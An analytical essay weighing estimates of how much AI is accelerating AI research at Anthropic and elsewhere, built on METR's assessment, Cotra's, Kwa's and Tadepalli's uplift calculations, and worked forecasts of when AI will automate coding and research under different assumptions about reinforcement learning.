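AI has to make researchers far more than twice as productive to double the pace of overall progress, and Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and used only its public version.

Her first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute grows at the sum of their growth rates, g_S for software and g_C for training compute. AI research speeds up only the software part. If overall progress becomes *a* times as fast, software progress has to become

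m = a + (a − 1) × g_C / g_S

times as fast. If compute and software used to contribute equally, a doubling of overall progress requires software to improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widened this to a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift has to equal the square of the speedup in software progress. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

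The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset this difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the number of human researchers grows about as fast as before. AI's uplift therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Suppose software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes an uplift of 6.25. If several months at this pace make the next improvements 26% harder to find, research effort has to rise by 26%. That takes 1.26², or about 1.6, times as much labour, which raises the required uplift to about 10. Cotra's own estimate is also about 10, and she calls it very uncertain.

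An uplift of 10 means that AI is as useful as letting every researcher do ten days of work each day. Cotra stresses that this is worth much more than having ten times as many employees, who would have to divide the work and coordinate with one another.

The table applies the first two steps to other speed-ups, without the allowance for harder ideas.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Labour uplift needed if software supplied half of earlier progress | If software supplied two-thirds |
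|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 times | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 25 | 16 |

If AI caused all of the acceleration, the range METR would not find surprising implies a labour uplift of between about 2 and 25. Cotra's method magnifies any error in METR's estimate, so her tenfold figure can't be more reliable than the doubling she started from.

### What employees report and what they merge

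In October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra thought this matched her estimate surprisingly well. It is weak support for her estimate, though, because the figure came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

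People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Averages can also hide large differences between people. In November 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean above 3, according to a LessWrong discussion started by wunan. Participants in the discussion doubted both figures.

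Even an accurate estimate of the speedup from AI can overstate the value it adds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked mainly how much more value they created with AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a few minutes instead of several days, but if the researcher would never have built it by hand, the dashboard may add little to the research.

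In July, Thomas Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by estimating researcher uplift from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helped only with code, and that code and other work contributed equally to research. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

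The estimated uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they move time to other tasks as coding gets faster. AI must then have sped up coding about 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, so a speed-up of about 4.2-fold is enough, and the formula gives 3.07.

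The amount of useful code matters much more. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable work. Adjusting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Employees may also write code that contributes little to research, or spend more time coding because AI has made it fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusions.

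Kwa thought progress would double at a labour uplift of about 3.5, while Cotra thought it would take about 10. They differ mostly because Kwa's doubling covers research alone, while Cotra's includes the part of progress that comes from training compute, which AI does not speed up. By the method in the table above, Kwa's uplift of 2.8 corresponds to overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast by autumn, the labour uplift would have had to rise to between 4.2 and 5.8. This is a large increase in a few months, but Anthropic had better models by then, and Kwa had not counted help with work other than coding.

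The autumn estimate surprised other experts too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was then as useful as having employees work at four times their normal speed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

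### Extra researchers or extra chips

Cotra's calculation holds experiment compute to its old path. Karthik Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have had good reason to add more. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) used a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour, from people or AI, and K is compute for experiments. An increase of 1% in labour speeds up software progress by about 0.55%, and an increase of 1% in compute speeds it up by about 0.45%.

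Suppose AI multiplies research labour by *k*. Researchers now have many more experiments ready to run, so each extra chip is worth more. If chips still cost the same, the company gains by adding them until experiment compute has also risen by a factor of *k*. Software progress then rises by a factor of k^0.55 × k^0.45, which equals *k*. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%.

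Tadepalli applied this division to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, 44% of the acceleration came from AI itself, 36% came from experiment compute, and the other 20% remains unexplained. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as a cause, but Anthropic could still have given more of its chips to experiments.

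If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's labour uplift is too high as well. Under his formula, making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute follows its previous trend, but only 2.5 times the labour if compute rises along with labour.

Tadepalli's result depends heavily on the cost of extra chips. Anthropic has to buy them or divert them from training or serving customers, and he accepts that each addition is likely to cost more than the last. The table uses his formula and assumes Anthropic keeps adding chips until the next one is no longer worth its cost.

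| Rise in the cost of the next chip with each doubling of experiment compute | AI's share of the joint effect of labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

AI's share of the whole acceleration is more than half if the cost rises by more than about 15% with each doubling. The claim that AI accounts for less than half is therefore fragile, but the broader point holds because experiment compute still has a noticeable share in every row. Compute's share would be larger if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. In that case, Tadepalli found, AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

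He also answered the objection that companies may be slow to move chips between projects. AI could have supplied 80% of the joint effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He found this hard to believe because the leading laboratories pay close attention to how they allocate compute.

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the gains from extra experiments, because the compute became useful only once AI could supply more ideas and code. This is defensible, since Anthropic might never have added the chips without AI, and AI would have helped less with fewer chips. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because if extra chips supplied much of the acceleration, Anthropic has to keep increasing experiment compute faster than it used to, or the pace of research will fall back even as its models improve.

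METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the following twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but takes this as a sign that Anthropic can keep adding chips. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much compute it gave to experiments before and after the acceleration. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three measures that the company wants laboratories to report.

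### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland and colleagues published their revised forecast. From METR's doubling, 80% of which METR attributed to AI, they inferred that AI was already speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) This speedup put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

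Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast was the project's most aggressive, but even his version of the model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues reported August medians for him that imply coding uplift would grow from 2 to about 2.5 by November. If researchers spend half of their time coding, a coding uplift of 2.5 gives a labour uplift of about 1.6, which makes software progress 1.26 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.13 times as fast. By the same rough calculation, reaching 1.7 through coding alone would take a coding uplift of about 33, which is close to the project's median for AC. The full model also includes research taste and many other factors, so this calculation shows only why 1.7 by November looked so early.

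Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure to explain the error, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. For the new forecast, they used several simpler methods alongside the old model.

| Method | Date of SAR | What it leaves out or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
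| Extending employees' reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Reports that may be too high |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
| Extending the gain in software research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | A steady rise in the gain per point |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 | Software progress that can sustain its own acceleration |
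| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The August parameter ranges |

In the last method, the group runs the model many times with different parameters, keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and looks at when SAR arrives in them. The median is February 2027. Dates move later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the increase from May to November was smaller than in most of the runs that met only the November condition.

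February 2027 is the hardest of these dates to believe. In the typical run the group kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In the task tests, Fable 5 chose between research proposals only slightly better than chance, which suggests weaker judgement. If Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from faster coding and more experiments, the runs the group kept place AI too close to SAR.

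The other methods mostly avoid that assumption but share much of their evidence. Staff polls, automation levels and AECI all come from Anthropic, so agreement between the resulting dates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A trend in automated tasks can also slow near the end if the last tasks are the hardest. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data in the same way and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

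Cotra reached an even earlier date by assuming that the acceleration compounds. In her simple extrapolation, better models speed up researchers, who produce still better models sooner, and superintelligence arrives within a year. This is an extreme case because it leaves no time for a new bottleneck to slow this feedback loop.

METR's estimate could also be too high. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24, so someone who fully trusted the August model would need evidence at least 24 times as likely under a large speed-up as under a smaller one to think the large one more likely. METR's assessment is probably weaker evidence than that, since 1.3 would not have surprised its own staff. But Lifland and colleagues had good reason to doubt their model, because they had already changed its foundations several times. All of them now expect SAR in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow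 AI development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance before 2029.

All of these methods extend a recent pace that includes RL's contribution, and most of them work only if that pace lasts for about another year. A sharp fall in the gains from RL during the first half of 2027 could still push SAR past the end of that year, unless pretraining or something else quickly replaced those gains.

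### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

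This is evidence that having AI write most of the code does not by itself accelerate progress, as economic arguments about bottlenecks predict. It doesn't refute METR's findings about Anthropic, since the two companies may use AI differently and their indexes contain different tests. A forecast of SAR would also come true if only one company reached it. But DeepMind's experience makes it riskier to assume that the whole industry is moving at the pace of Anthropic's doubling.

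Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark is compatible with the October report if AI's contribution grew after the company collected its data. AI could also contribute a great deal without speeding up research if ideas had become so much harder to find that human researchers alone would have slowed down.

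### Gains before RL begins

OpenAI's data come from an earlier stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published on 22 November, records its base models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The overall loss is the average over a long text, in this case OpenAI's own code.

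METR calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest that the loss should instead fall more slowly over time. They divide the loss into a part that no model can remove and a part that shrinks by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. If that proportion is 10%, the removable part falls from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Unless OpenAI's compute suddenly grew far faster, better methods or data must have produced much of the improvement.

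These gains can't come directly from RL, because OpenAI measured them in base models. They make it doubtful that RL is still the main source of progress at OpenAI, though they don't show how much each training stage contributes to a finished model. RL may have helped indirectly, since agents that learned to code through RL can run more pretraining experiments, much as Anthropic's researchers now test ideas they would once have skipped. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

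This evidence weakens Toby Ord's forecast the most, because that forecast rested partly on the belief that pretraining had stalled. A better base model can also raise the limit of what RL can achieve, so gains from RL that appear to be flattening on one model could recover on the next.

Faster pretraining may matter even more for SAR than for AC. If Greenblatt is right that models get most of their judgement from pretraining, OpenAI's gains could shorten the delay between automated coding and automated research. The loss on OpenAI's own code is only indirect evidence of this, because a model can learn to predict code accurately without getting better at deciding which experiment to run.

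## Which assumptions decide the order: a worked comparison

OpenAI's pretraining gains make it harder to guess what share of current progress comes from RL, and no developer has published a figure. That share largely determines how long flattening would delay automation. A short calculation with round numbers, which none of the forecasters made, illustrates why.

Suppose AC is 21 months away at the current pace, as Kokotajlo's August estimates for the AI Futures Project implied, and RL accounts for a share *s* of that pace. Suppose also that RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year for another six months, then fourfold a year, that every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, and that all other sources of progress continue as before.

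RL's contribution then drops to a fifth of what it was, from three tenfold increases a year to about 0.6, and the overall pace drops from 1 to

1 − *s* + 0.2*s* = 1 − 0.8*s*.

By then developers have covered six of the 21 months of progress. The other 15 take longer, so the total wait in months is

T = 6 + 15 / (1 − 0.8*s*).

If *s* is 0.7, the pace falls to 0.44 and AC arrives about 40 months after mid-August 2026, in December 2029. If *s* is 0.3, the pace falls only to 0.76 and AC arrives after about 26 months, in October 2028. RL compute growth slows before AC in both cases, but this delays AC by 19 months in the first case and by less than five in the second.

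The same formula can represent the other two kinds of flattening if RL's remaining contribution is smaller than a fifth.

| What happens to RL after six months | RL's remaining contribution | Months to AC if *s* = 0.7 | Months to AC if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows to fourfold a year | One fifth | 40 | 26 |
| Compute growth slows and each tenfold increase adds half as much | One tenth | 47 | 27 |
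| RL reaches a ceiling | None | 56 | 27 |

With *s* at 0.3, even a complete halt to RL's gains delays AC by only about six months. RL's share of progress matters more than how its gains flatten.

The slowdown may also have happened already. xAI's RL compute had roughly caught up with its pretraining compute by July 2025. If the other leading developers caught up before August 2026, the present pace already reflects slower growth in RL compute. In that case, this cause would not reduce the pace further, and AC would still be 21 months away.

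### Estimating RL's share

Comparing progress before and after developers scaled up RL gives a rough estimate of RL's share of that progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. If RL caused all of the speedup and everything else continued at its historical pace, RL's share was 1 − 135/210, or about 0.36. The formula then gives a wait of 27 months.

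Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which by the same method gives a share of 0.48 and a wait of about 30 months. That share could be too high, because the method credits RL with any speed-up that came from AI helping researchers. It could also be too low if pretraining slowed when developers moved their compute to RL, because RL then had to make up for that loss as well as supply the extra speed. A share of 0.7 would fit Toby Ord's belief in 2025 that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's newer data make such a high share less likely, so 0.3 to 0.5 seems a better guess.

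### Getting to automation first

AC can still come before the slowdown if the slowdown is later, the threshold for AC is lower, or AI speeds up progress more. The next table changes one of these at a time and holds everything else fixed. Uplift here means coding uplift, which Kokotajlo put at 2 in August and expected to reach 20 at AC.

| Change | Months to AC if *s* = 0.7 | Months to AC if *s* = 0.3 | Which comes first |
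|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 26 | Slowdown |
| Slowdown after 12 months | 32 | 24 | Slowdown |
| Slowdown after 21 months | 21 | 21 | Both together |
| AC at an uplift of 10 | 28 | 19 | Slowdown |
| AC at an uplift of 3.3 | 6 | 6 | Both together |
| All progress 1.5 times as fast | 24 | 17 | Slowdown |
| All progress 3.5 times as fast | 6 | 6 | Both together |

A much later slowdown is hard to believe. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, RL training that starts 16 times smaller catches up with them in six months. For RL to sustain its faster growth for 21 months, it would have to start about 16,000 times smaller, and the leading developers passed that point long ago.

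A threshold of 3.3 is no more plausible, because Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April and the company still needed its software engineers. Their figure is more useful as an estimate of current uplift. If uplift was already 4 in August, the slowdown lengthens the wait for AC from 13 months to 23 with *s* at 0.7, or to 16 with *s* at 0.3.

The speed-up of 1.5 is the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred for November divided by the 1.13 that Kokotajlo's August estimates implied. A correction of this size nearly cancels the delay when *s* is 0.7 and more than cancels it when *s* is 0.3, but it doesn't put AC before the slowdown.

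A slowdown delays automation less when automation is closer. One of the November methods extends the recent growth in AI's research taste and puts SAR in September 2027, about ten months after the update. If RL slowed down six months into that period, SAR would move to February 2028 with *s* at 0.7, but only to October 2027 with *s* at 0.3. The project's forecast for 2027 can therefore still hold after a sharp slowdown in RL compute if RL supplies a modest share of progress.

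### A higher threshold for research

So far the calculation has stopped at automated coding. If skill at coding transfers poorly to research, SAR requires more progress than AC, say another 12 months at the present pace, for a total of 33. With the slowdown, SAR arrives in month 67 if *s* is 0.7 and in month 42 if *s* is 0.3. The gap between AC and SAR grows from 12 months to 27 in the first case and 16 in the second.

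Nobody knows how large the gap is. The AI Futures Project reports that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Eli Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. But models did little better than chance on the research proposals in TASTE. The P-Zero result is therefore evidence that models can learn taste where outcomes are easy to score, but weaker evidence that they will have it elsewhere.

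If transfer is poor enough, flattening may matter less for SAR. Suppose RL on code adds nothing to research taste, which improves only through pretraining, as Greenblatt tentatively suggested. If taste is 33 months from the level SAR needs, it will reach that level in month 33 even if RL slows. With *s* at 0.7, coding skill reaches AC in month 40, so SAR arrives then instead of in month 67. This result holds only if pretraining keeps improving and supplies the judgement that researchers need.

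### Feedback from research labour

The 21-month estimate also leaves out the growing help that AI gives to AI research. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt thinks software supplies about two-thirds of all progress. In his formula, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 if experiment compute stays on its usual path. If half of research time used to go to coding, a coding uplift of *u* gives a labour uplift of √*u*, and overall progress goes

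(1 + 2*u*^0.275) / 3

times as fast as it would without AI. The exponent is half of 0.55 because of the square root.

At today's assumed uplift of 2, the formula gives 1.14. At AC's uplift of 20, it gives 1.85, so progress is about 1.6 times as fast as now by the time AC arrives. If the pace rises continuously, AC takes 17 months instead of 21 without a slowdown in RL. With the slowdown, it takes 31 months instead of 40 if *s* is 0.7. If *s* is 0.3, it takes 21 months instead of 26, so faster research makes up for the whole delay.

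Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With *s* at 0.7, these give waits of 35 and 29 months respectively, so the exponent matters less than RL's share. Similarly, when Thomas Kwa of METR varied labour's weight relative to compute in his own model, his dates changed only modestly, because automation increases labour while compute also grows quickly. His dates moved most when he assumed that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate, or that each gain in capability automates fewer tasks.

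How much labour AI already supplies is more disputed. Tadepalli calculated from Greenblatt's formula that a labour uplift of 7 would make Anthropic willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to keep its best AI. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converted this into a labour uplift of about 1.3, which makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

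That figure understates the total help AI gives, because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It is still a useful check on Anthropic's informal polls, since people may find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to offer to give up colleagues and chips. If OpenAI's answers are closer to the truth for the industry, feedback will offset less of a slowdown in RL.

A forecaster can't choose the strength of this feedback and RL's share of progress, *s*, independently. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI's labour caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic needs another explanation, such as RL having made progress easier. Doubt about feedback therefore tends to go with a larger *s*. The most consistent combinations are a large *s* with little feedback, which gives a wait of 40 months, and a small *s* with strong feedback, which gives 21 months. The acceleration can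 support either one, depending on what caused it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that each source of progress contributes separately, but RL's gains overlap with those from better base models, longer reasoning and AI help with research. A developer that lost RL's direct gains might therefore lose more than the share *s*, or might recover part of the loss by moving compute back to pretraining.

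To keep the overall pace unchanged after RL slows, all other sources of progress together would have to speed up 2.9-fold if *s* is 0.7, but only 1.3-fold if *s* is 0.3. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes it plausible that pretraining could make up some of the difference, but the formula can't include that fall because loss and capability are on different scales.

Compute and software are also hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but 4-fold in one with 100,000 times as much compute. Slower growth in compute would reduce the gains from such methods, so the "other" progress in the formula might slow too. Davidson guesses that this would slow an AI-driven acceleration only slightly, given how companies probably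 measure their algorithmic progress, but the companies have not published the data needed to test his guess.

The feedback case assumes that better methods speed up research as soon as somebody finds them. In reality, a company first has to train a new model with them, which would slow the acceleration. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August and got a somewhat slower acceleration after AC. The feedback case also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, which would lengthen the wait further. Because the assumptions are so simple, the differences between the results are more informative than the dates themselves.

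### The forecasters' assumptions side by side

The forecasters rarely state their assumptions in comparable terms, so some entries in this table are inferred. The Epoch AI entries rely mostly on Josh You's analysis. The last column gives the change that would most easily reverse the order each forecaster implies.

| Forecaster | Returns to RL | Transfer | Value of research labour | What would reverse the order |
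|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Equal gains from each tenfold rise in effective compute; equal gains from RL itself (inferred) | Coding skill and research taste rise together | High, because better taste gets more from each experiment | Research taste falls years behind coding, and RL flattens in between (inferred) |
| Epoch AI authors | Roughly equal gains from each tenfold increase so far | Highly uncertain outside mathematics and coding | No estimate from You; useful but not yet a replacement for people (inferred from other authors) | RL compute proves far smaller than You estimated, so its fast growth outlasts the wait for automation (inferred) |
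| Mechanize founders | Poor on narrow tasks, better in richer environments | Poor now, broad once environments vary enough | Limited by experiment compute and data | AI builds and checks its own varied environments before the shortage takes hold (inferred) |
| Toby Ord | Steady but low, with ten times the RL worth about three times the inference | Mostly narrow (suspected by Ord) | Doubtful, since self-improvement might not work | Better algorithms make each increase in RL worth its cost for longer (inferred) |

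The AI Futures Project's predicted order is the most vulnerable to poor transfer. If SAR required another 12 months of progress at the recent pace, its date would move from September 2027 to September 2028 even if RL never slowed. With a slowdown after six months and *s* at 0.7, the date would move to around May 2030, leaving much more time for returns to fall or a ceiling to appear.

You's order is the hardest to reverse, because RL compute at some developers has probably caught up with pretraining already. But he predicted only that compute growth would slow, so his order is compatible with AC arriving on the AI Futures Project's August schedule. In October, his successors at Epoch AI, David Owen and Lynette Bye, looked more directly at automation and answered "not yet" when asking whether AI could automate AI research.

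For Mechanize's founders, the order depends as much on the endpoint as on the supply of environments. According to *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought an intelligence explosion implausible, though they expected AI to eventually make the economy double every year or two. If AI learned to build its own environments, RL might still be improving when a company reached AC. RL would be much less likely to keep improving until software engineering was fully automated, which the founders expected to happen late.

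Ord's order depends partly on the price of RL, so better returns could reverse it. In its reply, Epoch AI pointed to improvements in algorithms and tasks. If these doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute just as compute growth slowed, RL would keep two-fifths of its former contribution instead of one-fifth. With *s* at 0.7, AC would then arrive after 32 months instead of 40, and developers would have more reason to keep paying for RL until it arrived.
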